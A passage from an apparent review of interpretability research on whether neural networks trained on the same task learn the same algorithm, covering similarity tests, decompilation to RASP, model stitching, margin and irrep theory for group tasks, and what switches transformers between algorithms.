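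In their second experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 small and medium with Pythia models on indirect-object identification (IOI). They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unimportant heads with those from sentences in which the two names were swapped, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, were more similar than the others, for unexplained reasons.

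They interpret the low score between families as a difference in algorithm, because earlier studies had described different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. But those circuits share their main steps, and GPT-2 medium lowers the logit of the repeated name, much as Pythia does. GPT-2 and Pythia models also learned from different text and encode positions differently, so their activations could differ even if they use the same algorithm. We would need models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that are known to share one, to separate these explanations.

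The third experiment used only GPT-2 and compared two tasks. In one, the model saw examples like "tree:noun, run:verb" and had to name the part of speech of another word. In the other, it predicted the next token in 100 sentences of web text. Across all tokens, congruity between the tasks was 0.48. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or quotation mark, or punctuation that ends a sentence. For articles and prepositions, it was about average. Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern, reasoning that closing a bracket or ending a sentence depends mainly on grammar, while choosing between "a" and "the" depends more on meaning.

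The average of 0.48 is higher than the score among the four sorting methods, even though it comes from comparing two different tasks, naming parts of speech and predicting text in general. A congruity score therefore means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

### What the theorems show

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how different two algorithms can be, given the similarity of two networks' activations:

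D ≤ s₁ + s₂ + d + e + 2u

D ≥ (d − e) / (L + 1)

D, the distance between the algorithms, is the farthest an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The s terms measure how widely each algorithm's implementations vary, and d is the distance between the activations. The error e combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error from linearly mapping each network's activations to its outputs or back. The term u measures what the activations leave out about the circuit, and L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations.

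The upper limit is useful only if s₁ and s₂ are small. They will be large for an algorithm that networks can implement in many different ways, and similar activations then guarantee little. The theorems also assume that linear maps can convert every layer's activations into the final output and back. This seems unrealistic for the early layers of a language model, which usually haven't computed the answer yet, so e may be large too.

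A more serious problem is that the lower limit can't show that two algorithms differ. A lemma in the same paper proves that, under these assumptions, d is never larger than e, so the right-hand side of the second formula is never above zero. The case for the test rests mainly on the experiments, and the permutation networks are the only ones whose algorithms the researchers knew for certain.

The test also requires knowing beforehand which parts don't matter. For IOI, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already worked out. They point out that a known circuit isn't strictly necessary, because activation patching can quickly identify heads that don't matter individually. But such heads can matter together, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do, so a variant that changes several at once might no longer run the original algorithm.

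### Turning transformers into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach. They explain each network automatically by converting it, in two stages, into a program that people can read and compare.

In the first stage, they rewrite the transformer as a program in their own version of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling step in each layer. Every path that information can take through the network gets its own variable, so the program grows quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes more than 16 million.

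In the second stage, they remove whatever has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple instructions, such as "attend to positions where the key equals the query". They group lines together at first to avoid writing out the full program. The conversion counts as successful if the short program's complete output matches the network's on at least 90% of inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to three lines, which count each character's occurrences and choose the character with the highest count.

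The method also recovered induction without being set up to search for it. Its program for copying a string with no repeated tokens is the two-head algorithm that Olsson and colleagues described.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, they found networks that still worked on the longer strings, and they converted networks for all 8 into short programs. They couldn't convert the best networks for the other 3. They also tried 17 formal languages, where a network must predict which symbols can come next. Networks generalised to longer strings on 14 of these, and the conversion succeeded for 9.

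### Ten seeds for each task

Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, using the same architecture and different seeds. The table shows how many networks they could convert, how many different circuits remained after they removed the unimportant connections, and how many different programs those circuits produced.

| Task | Networks converted | Different circuits | Different programs |
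|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Find the more frequent bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Find the more frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| List the numbers between two given numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort a list | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy a string with no repeated tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy a string with no repeated pairs of tokens | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse a string with no repeated tokens | 9 | 5 | 4 |

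In four of the eight tasks, the ten networks gave fewer distinct programs than circuits. In two of those, all ten gave the same program, although their circuits differed. Different circuits can give the same program because a program doesn't record which layer or head carries out a step. These results are some of the clearest evidence that networks can share an algorithm without sharing a circuit.

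Sorting shows the opposite pattern, in which networks share one circuit but implement two programs. A circuit specifies which components are connected but not what they compute, so networks with the same circuit can perform different operations. Huang and colleagues also compared the matrices in networks with the same circuit and found an average correlation of 0.96 for sorting, but only 0.67 for reversing a string.

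Some of the programs use clearly different methods. To copy a string with no repeated pairs, a network has to use the last two tokens to predict the next one. One program uses an MLP to record combinations of three tokens, while another uses only attention.

Other differences between programs may be less meaningful, because one network can yield different programs depending on how strongly the procedure favours short ones. The researchers couldn't convert 24 of the 80 networks and left them out of the results, so the networks in the table may agree more than networks trained on these tasks usually do.

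The method has not been used on large language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a short program, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that the model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Moving activations between networks

Causal methods can also compare networks directly. In model stitching, researchers train a map that converts network A's activations into a form network B can use. They then run B's remaining layers on the converted activations and check whether B behaves as A would have.

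*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) explains why stitching can succeed even if the networks work differently. The map from A to B can use information that is in A's activations but that A itself doesn't use. It also needs to find only one activation in B that produces each required output, so it can ignore most of what B normally represents. Success from A to B also doesn't guarantee success from B to A.

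Grant's Model Alignment Search learns a rotation of each network's activity that separates the part affecting behaviour from the rest. It then transfers only that part from network A to network B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each network. The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction. Transferring all of the relevant activity doesn't require a candidate algorithm, whereas testing for causal abstraction does.

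The main experiments use a counting task. A network receives between 1 and 20 objects, followed by a signal, and must produce the same number of responses. Grant trained two-layer transformers and GRUs, an older recurrent design that carries a state forward from step to step. All of them solved the task almost perfectly.

The transfers worked well between GRUs with different seeds but mostly failed between GRUs and transformers, even though two standard measures of correlation suggested that the networks' internal states were fairly similar. Earlier research explains the failure. A GRU keeps a running count in its state, while the transformer works out the count again at every step from the earlier tokens. Overwriting the count therefore makes a GRU continue from the new number but has no effect on the transformer's next step.

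This is an example of two architectures that give the same answers using different algorithms. Tests based on the similarity of activations, including congruity, could miss the difference, because both networks represent the count but use it differently.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Grant also trained GRUs to respond with the count modulo 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network had a single internal variable for the number, but these variables transferred poorly between networks trained on different tasks. The networks could still be counting the same way but storing the number in different codes.

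Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible translation can make any algorithm fit, which is a reason to restrict the method to rotations. But this restriction can also make the method miss a shared algorithm. Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to exclude all irrelevant activity from a transfer. The experiments used only two seeds for each version of the task, and the one test on a language model compared versions trained to be toxic or non-toxic, not different algorithms.

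### What a verdict of "same" would need

To show convincingly that two networks run the same algorithm, researchers would first have to say which intermediate values the networks should share. For IOI, one such value is the position of the repeated name. They could save the signal that carries this position in GPT-2 small, translate it into Pythia's activations, and check whether Pythia then attends less to the name at that position. The transfer should also work in the other direction, and for names and sentences not used to fit the translation.

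The result would need controls with known answers. Networks that share an architecture but use different algorithms should fail the test. If they pass, the test may only be detecting the shared architecture. Networks from different families that use the same algorithm should pass. The researchers would also need a baseline from repeated runs on a single network.

Modular addition would be a demanding control. Two Pizza networks can run the same steps at different frequencies. For example, one might place the numbers on a circle with frequency 3 and the other with frequency 17. No linear map can turn one circle into the other, because the numbers are in a different order on each. A test based on linear similarity or rotations would probably show a difference. If researchers first relabelled the inputs so that the frequencies matched, as McCracken and colleagues did, the same test could detect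 the shared algorithm. They would need to know about this symmetry beforehand, so even a direct comparison can depend on partly understanding how the networks work.

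## Why does training favour these solutions?

The symmetry that complicates comparisons between networks also helps explain why so many networks find related solutions. Researchers have a detailed theory of this for one kind of task, combining the elements of a group, of which modular addition is the simplest case. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve modular addition.

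*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that solves the task without using particular frequencies. It works like a lookup table, with two neurons for every pair of numbers. For the pair 8 and 6, both neurons respond if only one of the numbers matches, and their effects cancel. If both numbers match, only one neuron responds, and it raises the logit of 14. This design needs 10,082 neurons modulo 71, and it would work just as well for a table of random answers.

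### Gromov's explicit weights

The theory builds on Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who wrote down weights that solve modular addition in a two-layer network. Its neurons square their inputs, which makes the mathematics easier than with ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency and three phases:

neuron's output = (cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

effect on logit of c = neuron's output × cos(wc + φ₃)

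Squaring produces a wave in a + b, along with several unwanted waves. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, every neuron contributes a term proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), and these terms add up. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted waves mostly cancel. McCracken and colleagues later described much the same arrangement for ReLU neurons.

Gromov also trained such networks with plain gradient descent. Once they generalised, their weights were periodic, and their phases approximately satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. This shows that training finds solutions of this kind, but doesn't explain why it favours them.

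### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues' answer is that these weights separate right answers from wrong ones most efficiently. They define a network's margin on one input as:

margin = logit of the right answer − highest logit of any wrong answer

A network's margin is its smallest margin on any input. Doubling every weight in a network with squaring neurons multiplies its logits by eight, so comparing margins is fair only between networks with the same total weight size.

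Training often includes a small penalty on large weights. If the penalty is tiny, the weights grow large, and the loss then depends almost entirely on the input with the smallest margin. Suppose that on two inputs with two possible answers each, network A has a margin of 2 on both, while network B has margins of 5 and 1. B's average margin is higher, but if we multiply all logits by 5, B's total loss is about 0.0067 and A's is about 0.00009. Colin Wei and others proved in 2019 that as the penalty approaches zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach this network.

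To find the largest margin for modular addition, Morwani and colleagues first considered an easier quantity, the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones. Each neuron adds to this lead separately, in proportion to:

sum over frequencies of strength₁ × strength₂ × strength₃ × cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

The three strengths measure how much of the frequency is in the neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The cosine is largest when the phases satisfy Gromov's condition. Each neuron uses a single frequency because the strengths are multiplied together. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 71% of its former value, and their product falls to 35%. The two frequencies together then contribute only 71% as much as one frequency did.

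The average lead can't be smaller than the margin, and the two are equal only if all wrong answers get the same logit and every input has the same margin. A single frequency can't meet these conditions, because a cosine gives different logits to different wrong answers. Adding all the frequencies in equal amounts does meet them, and modulo 71 the sum gives the right answer a logit of 35 and every wrong answer a logit of −0.5. Morwani and colleagues proved that every network with the largest margin has single-frequency neurons and uses all the frequencies. The lookup table also gives all wrong answers the same logit, but for the same total weight size, its margin is about a sixth of the maximum.

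The proof applies to two-layer networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, which is 280 for p = 71. It measures total weight size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the usual squares. In an experiment with 500 neurons and a penalty on this measure, the network approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power.

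McCracken and colleagues trained one-layer MLPs with a separate input for each number, as in the proof, and these networks fit the prediction that all frequencies are used. Their networks with learned number vectors used only a handful of frequencies, which is enough to get the right answer but doesn't give the largest margin in the idealised network.

For other groups, irreps take the place of frequencies. Morwani and colleagues proved that if all of a group's irreps can be written with real numbers, each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses just one irrep. Under a further condition, which holds for permutations of up to five items, the network uses every irrep except the trivial one. For S5, the proof requires at least 1,190 neurons. The S5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail had 128, so it isn't surprising that those networks left out some irreps.

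Margins can't be the whole explanation. Gromov's networks learned single-frequency neurons even though they had no weight penalty and minimised the squared error, which is lowest when the outputs match fixed targets, not when the margin is largest. Explaining this requires looking at how the weights change during training.

### One irrep at a time

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues studied two-layer networks that combine a sequence of k elements. The networks start with weights close to zero and are trained to minimise the squared error over all possible sequences. The loss falls in steps. At first, all the neurons are "dormant", with weights too small to affect the output. These weights slowly turn towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. When some neurons reach a good direction, their weights grow quickly, the loss drops, and the neurons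 that are still dormant adjust to the error that is left.

Marchetti and colleagues proved that the best direction for a dormant neuron always uses a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). Of the irreps the network hasn't yet learned, it is the one with the highest score:

score = strength^(k + 1) / (r × dimension)^((k − 1)/2)

The strength measures how strongly the vectors encoding the group elements express the irrep, and r is 1 if the irrep is its own conjugate and 2 otherwise. The proof uses a Fourier transform for groups, which splits the benefit of a neuron into one term per irrep. The terms for irreps the network has already learned cancel. Each remaining term is a product of weights, so concentrating on one irrep increases the benefit for the same reason as in the margin argument.

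If each element has its own input, every nontrivial irrep has a strength of 1, and the formula favours low-dimensional irreps. For the symmetries of a triangle, the sign irrep scores 1 whether the network combines two elements or five, while the two-dimensional irrep's score falls from 0.71 to 0.25. In experiments, the delay between learning the sign irrep and the two-dimensional one grew with sequence length, although the starting weights were also larger for longer sequences.

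This may explain why Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks combined only two elements, did not find a strict order by dimension. Marchetti and colleagues see the predicted order as a form of strong universality, because the group and the encoding determine it regardless of the seed.

The full account of how networks learn one irrep after another assumes, without proof, that neurons stay with their irrep while their weights grow. The paper's experiments suggest that this is approximately true when the starting weights are small. The type of neuron also matters. ReLU networks learned irreps in a similar order, but networks with two other common types of neuron learned several at once for some sequence lengths.

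The theorem also assumes that no two irreps have the same score. In ordinary modular addition with a prime modulus and a separate input for each number, all frequencies have the same score, so the formula can't predict which ones a network will learn first.

### How starting weights break the tie

The June 2026 proof by He and colleagues covers this case for a two-layer network with squaring neurons, trained on every pair of elements. In the first stage of training, the weight vectors keep a fixed length and change only in direction. The logits start close to zero, so a simpler loss can approximate the real one.

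With the approximate loss, neurons don't affect one another. Each one changes its weights to increase a quantity that the researchers call its energy:

energy = sum over irreps of dimension × trace(C* × B × A)

The matrices A, B and C describe how the neuron's weights for the first element, the second element and the answer, respectively, use the irrep. C* is the conjugate transpose of C. In modular addition, the matrices are single numbers, and each term is the product of three strengths and a cosine that appeared in the margin argument.

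He et al. identified every point at which the energy could stop rising. A neuron can reach some of these points only if its starting weights satisfy exact equalities, which has zero probability for random weights. Others are unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. At all the remaining points, for every finite group, the neuron uses one irrep and its conjugate, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition or the equivalent for matrices.

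The theorem describes where neurons end up after unlimited training with the approximate loss, but the researchers proved only that training with the real loss gives similar weights for a limited time. Their proof that the trained neurons together give the right answers covers only groups in which elements can be combined in either order with the same result and no nontrivial irrep is its own conjugate, such as addition with an odd modulus. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

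He and colleagues also showed, for the same groups, how a neuron's starting weights determine its frequency. The stronger a frequency already is, the faster it grows in percentage terms, so a small initial lead widens until the other frequencies almost disappear. They compare this to a lottery. Their proof assumes that the phases already agree and that the input and output weights have matching strengths, which random weights would not satisfy exactly. In earlier work on modular addition, they found that ReLU networks learn similar features.

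### Do low or high dimensions have the advantage?

The two 2026 theories seem to conflict on the role of dimension. Marchetti and colleagues' formula favours low-dimensional irreps, but when He and colleagues trained a wide network on S4, more neurons learned high-dimensional irreps than low-dimensional ones. This is probably because high-dimensional irreps start with a larger share of the weights. A random weight vector for S4 has, on average, 37.5% of its squared length in each three-dimensional irrep and about 4% in the one-dimensional sign irrep.

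The results are compatible if we think of a neuron as climbing a landscape with one peak for each irrep. Marchetti and colleagues' formula identifies the highest peak, but under He and colleagues' proof, a neuron can settle on a lower one near its starting point. Marchetti and colleagues also measured the order in which a network learns irreps, whereas He and colleagues measured the share of neurons that use each one.

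Neither theory explains why networks trained on S5 prefer the standard irrep to the sign-standard irrep. Both irreps are four-dimensional, so when each group element has its own input, they have the same score and the same average share of the starting weights. The networks that show this preference have ReLU neurons. Wu and colleagues found that the sign-standard irrep needs a larger ReLU circuit, which suggests that the type of neuron matters.

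### Why universality is mixed

Together, these theories explain much of the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues observed. The symmetry of the task determines the possible solutions, because the group's irreps are the same for every network. Which irreps a network learns depends on how strongly the encoding expresses them and, when several are about equally strong, on the starting weights.

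The number of neurons should also affect how much networks vary between seeds. He et al. proved that, for addition with an odd modulus, each neuron is equally likely to learn any frequency. A very wide network should therefore use all frequencies about equally, so two seeds would give nearly the same mix, while a narrow network may miss some by chance. But the proof applies to networks with a separate input for each number. The best-known differences between seeds come from transformers with learned number vectors, which use only a few frequencies even when they have hundreds of neurons, and no theorem described here covers those transformers.

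### Beyond small networks and exact symmetry

None of the proofs includes attention, so they can't be used to predict whether a transformer will learn the Clock or the Pizza. They also assume that the network trains on every possible input. He et al. leave open what happens when it trains on only some of them, which is the usual condition for grokking. For deeper and recurrent networks, Marchetti et al. showed that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In one experiment, recurrent networks did learn irreps one at a time.

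The margin argument also applies to sparse parity, in which a network must find the product of a few relevant inputs, each 1 or −1, among many irrelevant ones. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a maximum-margin network, every active neuron gives all the relevant inputs weights of equal size and gives the rest zero weight. This task also has an exact symmetry, since swapping two relevant inputs never changes the answer. Less regular tasks can be much harder to learn. Gromov notes that neither transformers nor MLPs generalised on a³ + ab² + b modulo a prime, even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

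These results don't extend to language models. The proofs start from a known group and its irreps, and there is no obvious equivalent for recalling a fact or identifying an indirect object. Marchetti and colleagues suggest extending their analysis first to systems with irreversible steps and then to formal grammars, but they leave open how close this would bring it to covering language.

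## Which changes to data, architecture or seed switch the algorithm?

The proofs about groups don't cover attention, so researchers investigate what determines a transformer's algorithm by changing one factor at a time and checking which algorithm the network learns. Strengthening attention switched small networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and removing Mamba's convolution changed how it recalls pairs. Other experiments found similar switches in networks that track shuffles, continue random sequences or count.

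### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the order of three or five items after each shuffle in sequences of 100. For example, if three cards start in the order ABC and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then repeats both swaps, the correct answers are BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB.

A transformer that applied one shuffle per layer would need about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has only 12. Each network instead learned one of two methods that need fewer layers.

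The associative algorithm merges neighbouring shuffles. In the example, the first layer merges the first two swaps into one move, "put the first card last", and merges the other two into the same move. The second layer merges these two moves, which gives CAB. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles merged into each move, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes only a few layers however long the sequence is. An even number of swaps, such as four, can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then merges shuffles, as in the first method, to find which of the three is correct.

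To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence and then restored the original activations in one layer, at every position up to a chosen point. In some networks, this recovered everything about the answer except its parity over a range of layers and positions. A linear classifier could read the parity from the early or middle layers of these networks, but in the others it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. The parity networks also had attention heads that favoured odd shuffles. With three items, the clearest such head favoured them at 90% of sequence lengths, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative network.

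The two kinds of network also make different mistakes. On long sequences, parity networks still compute the parity correctly when they get the exact order wrong. Associative networks start to fail at both at the same length, and they usually stay accurate on longer sequences than parity networks do. Because the distinction predicts errors, it is reasonable to count these as two algorithms, although they share the merging step. Li and colleagues caution that some other procedure could produce the same test results.

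### What tips the balance

Changing only the order of the training data sometimes switched the algorithm. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with Pythia, models of several sizes, and pretrained models with ones that started from random weights. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity algorithm if not. Size had little effect. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in how they encode positions and arrange attention and MLPs, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

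The researchers could also choose the algorithm by adding a training stage. Models that first learned to predict only the parity, even pretrained Pythia models, went on to learn the parity algorithm. When models with random weights first learned to predict the next shuffle in texts that each favoured certain shuffles, they always learned the associative algorithm. The same stage with completely random texts had no effect. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them didn't determine the algorithm either, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity algorithm.

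A small pilot in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) partly supports this. A model trained from scratch tracked parity correctly up to position 90 but the exact state only up to position 8, as we'd expect from the parity algorithm. A model that started from a pretrained checkpoint stopped tracking both correctly at position 8. This second model had barely learned the task, so its result is little evidence that pretraining favours the associative algorithm.

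### Memorising or generalising

The variety of the training data can switch a transformer between memorising and generalising. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain picks each symbol at random, with odds that depend only on the symbol before it. Each training sequence came from one chain in a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains.

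Suppose a network has seen A B A B A C A and must predict the next symbol. Park and colleagues describe four procedures:

| | Using single symbols | Using pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from the sequence | A, B and C made up 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the sequence, so give them these odds | A was followed by B twice and C once, so give B 2/3 and C 1/3 |
| Retrieval of a memorised chain | find the training chains with similar symbol frequencies and use their odds after A | find the training chains that best explain the pairs and use their odds after A |

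Retrieval works better on familiar chains, while inference from pairs also works on new ones. To find out which procedure a network used, researchers first shuffled the sequence, which destroys information about pairs but not about frequencies. They then tested the network on a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to another random set of chains.

The networks ended up retrieving when trained on few chains, but learned to infer from pairs when trained on more than about 64. With 128 chains, a network became good at new chains after about 600 training steps, then slowly got worse at them as it returned to retrieval. Testing this network at two different times could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about its algorithm.

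The network's width and the design of the symbols affected which algorithm it learned. Making the network's vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for inference from pairs from 64 to 1,024. The researchers suggest that a wider network memorises faster. With two possible symbols instead of ten, inference from pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each token encoded both a symbol and the transition that led to it, retrieval from single symbols disappeared.

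### Which circuit forms first

Park and colleagues identified the procedures mainly from the networks' outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time. In both pair-based circuits, the first attention layer links each symbol to the one before it. In the inference circuit, the second layer acts as an induction head that averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

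For retrieval, the first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the second MLP uses the average to look up the memorised odds. When the researchers replaced the average with one from a different chain, the network used that chain's odds. The two circuits therefore differ in their intermediate results as well as their outputs.

With about 94 chains, whether a network developed an induction head depended on its starting weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different seeds on the same chains. Some soon developed an induction head, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. Few networks fell in between.

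The researchers attribute this to how fast each circuit forms. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Once one circuit predicts better, training strengthens it and weakens the learning signal for the other. They tested this in two ways. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous symbol, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains at which induction takes over. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain in use, raised that number about tenfold. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the correlation with the number of chains alone.

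One estimate is that networks trained on more than roughly 7,000 chains would never switch back to retrieval, while a second method put this limit at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, because a network that hasn't switched yet might still do so with more training. In a simplified model, the limit depended mainly on the width of the averaged code and on the second MLP. Removing one of this MLP's hidden layers reduced the limit tenfold.

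Changing the circuit doesn't always change the behaviour. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, the network couldn't form an induction head, but it could still learn to predict new chains if its vectors were wide enough to hold the odds for every pair of symbols. Both circuits estimate how often each symbol follows another, but the induction head looks up only the pairs it needs, while the other circuit first summarises all of them. As with Mamba and transformers, whether this counts as a new algorithm depends on whether the algorithm's description includes storage.

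### Counting by comparison or by inventory

Architecture can also determine which algorithms are available to a network. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) trained one-layer transformers to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. For example, A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. The main experiments used sequences of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32.

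In relation-based counting, attention compares each letter with the others. This is easy if the sequence begins with a special marker. In an idealised version, each B attends equally to the marker and to every B, so the marker gets half the attention when there is one B and a quarter when there are three. The marker's share depends only on the count, not on which letter is counted, so the MLP needs only one neuron to read the count from it.

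Without a marker, this method fails in an ordinary transformer. A position's attention weights must add up to 1, so any signal that all the letters share has the same strength whatever the count. The network has to use inventory-based counting instead, where the MLP uses one neuron per letter of the alphabet to measure how much of that letter is in the attention-weighted mix.

The trained networks behaved largely as this analysis predicts. A network with a marker reached 99.9% accuracy with two MLP neurons. Without a marker, networks with ordinary attention approached 100% only with about 32 or more neurons. Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 made relation-based counting possible again, even without a marker.

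To check the mechanism, Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of letters directly into the MLP. In a network with a marker, the predicted count depended on the marker's share and hardly on the letters. In networks without one, it depended mainly on the share of the letter being counted. The tests are less informative for networks that could use either method. The researchers found signs that these networks may combine the two, but could not establish which method training tends to produce.

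### Keeping a count or starting again

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) find that when networks must produce as many responses as there were objects, recurrent networks keep a running count, while transformers recount at every step. They explain that a running count has to be updated at each token, but a transformer can pass it to a new position only once per layer, so a two-layer transformer can't carry one through 20 objects.

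The researchers tested this by replacing the first layer's entire output at one position with the output from a different sequence. In 96% of trials, the transformers continued as if nothing had changed. They normally trained five seeds for each set-up, so the difference between architectures is unlikely to be due to chance.

The training data also affected how the transformers counted. In the basic task, a token's position is a good clue to how many objects came before it. A procedure that adds 1 for each object and subtracts 1 for each response correctly predicted the effect of 80% of interchange interventions. For transformers trained with meaningless tokens inserted at random, which made position less informative, this rose to 93.5%. The transformers trained on the basic task had probably relied partly on position.

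For recurrent networks, using the same token for objects and responses made the algorithm harder to identify. When the tokens differed, a rotation of the network's state could isolate a single count that rises and then falls, but rotations worked poorly when the token was shared. A more flexible linear transformation then matched more than 95% of interventions whether the proposed algorithm kept one count or two, so this result couldn't distinguish between them. Sharing a token may have changed the algorithm or only how the network stores the numbers.

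### Comparing the factors

| Factor | What changed | What it switched | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | data order, when tracking shuffles | associative or parity algorithm | either can result from the same set-up |
| Seed | starting weights, with 94 Markov chains | inference or retrieval | either, but mainly near the boundary |
| Data | number of Markov chains | inference or retrieval | consistent away from the boundary |
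| Data | an earlier stage of parity training | parity algorithm | consistent |
| Architecture | marker at the start, when counting letters | makes comparison possible | without it, ordinary attention needs an inventory |
| Architecture | recurrent network or shallow transformer | running count or recount | too few layers rule out a running count |

Architecture affects the choice of algorithm most reliably when it rules one out. When several algorithms remain possible, the data and earlier training can favour one of them, and the seed matters most when none has a clear advantage. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, since no study has varied all three factors over a wide range on one task. Li and colleagues come closest. They found that pretraining changes which algorithm Pythia tends to learn but not which one GPT-2 tends to learn, so the effect of pretraining depends on the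 architecture.

Many differences between seeds affect only the implementation. Every parity network for three items that Li and colleagues plotted arranged the six possible orders as the corners of a triangular prism, but runs differed in which orders they paired. Huang and colleagues likewise recovered the same program from networks with different circuits. Counting how often seeds produce different circuits would therefore overstate how often they produce different algorithms.

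### Predicting the switch before training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for when a transformer memorises its training tasks and when it generalises:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1 − α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty

N is the number of training steps. The loss advantage is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and the complexity penalty reflects how much longer a program for memorising would be. The researchers estimate program length by compressing the code and data each procedure needs, then raise it to a power β. A network should start with the simpler procedure and switch to memorising when the loss term exceeds the complexity penalty. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time until the switch.

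They tested the formula on estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting a noisy straight-line relationship, and classifying items. For each set-up, they fitted only α, β and γ to some of the networks' outputs, then predicted the rest, including outputs under conditions not used in the fit. The predictions correlated at 0.97 with the networks' outputs on the urn task and explained 97% of the variance on the line-fitting task. Wider MLPs had a smaller fitted penalty and memorised more, in line with Park and colleagues' results for wider vectors.

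The formula predicts behaviour rather than circuits, and researchers can use it only once they know the two candidate procedures and have trained some networks. It makes the same prediction for every seed, so it can't explain why Gibson and colleagues' networks split across seeds at 94 chains. With very varied data, the formula implies that networks eventually memorise unless memorising predicts almost no better than generalising, whereas Gibson and colleagues argue that a network can run out of capacity to memorise.

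Theory can sometimes give the threshold without any fitting. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies networks that decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. A network can do this by combining short connections into longer paths, or it can use a shortcut and guess that two points are connected if both have many links. A transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps, or 9 steps for two layers. The study proves that training on graphs within this limit favours the correct, path-finding algorithm, while including a large share of harder graphs beyond it favours the shortcut. Experiments with simplified and standard transformers support this result.

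The effect of an individual seed is harder to predict. Li and colleagues could not tell before training which algorithm a model would learn, but after 10,000 training steps they could tell from whether its parity predictions improved before its exact answers. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached different solutions, which researchers could partly identify from the networks' activity on the training inputs.

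*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied transformers that classify strings of brackets. The training data fits two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every bracket to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. Attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings were more common in models that applied the nesting rule to new strings. But removing one type of these heads weakened the nesting behaviour, while removing another type strengthened it. An attention pattern can therefore help predict which rule a model will follow, even when the head that produces it makes the model less likely to follow that rule.
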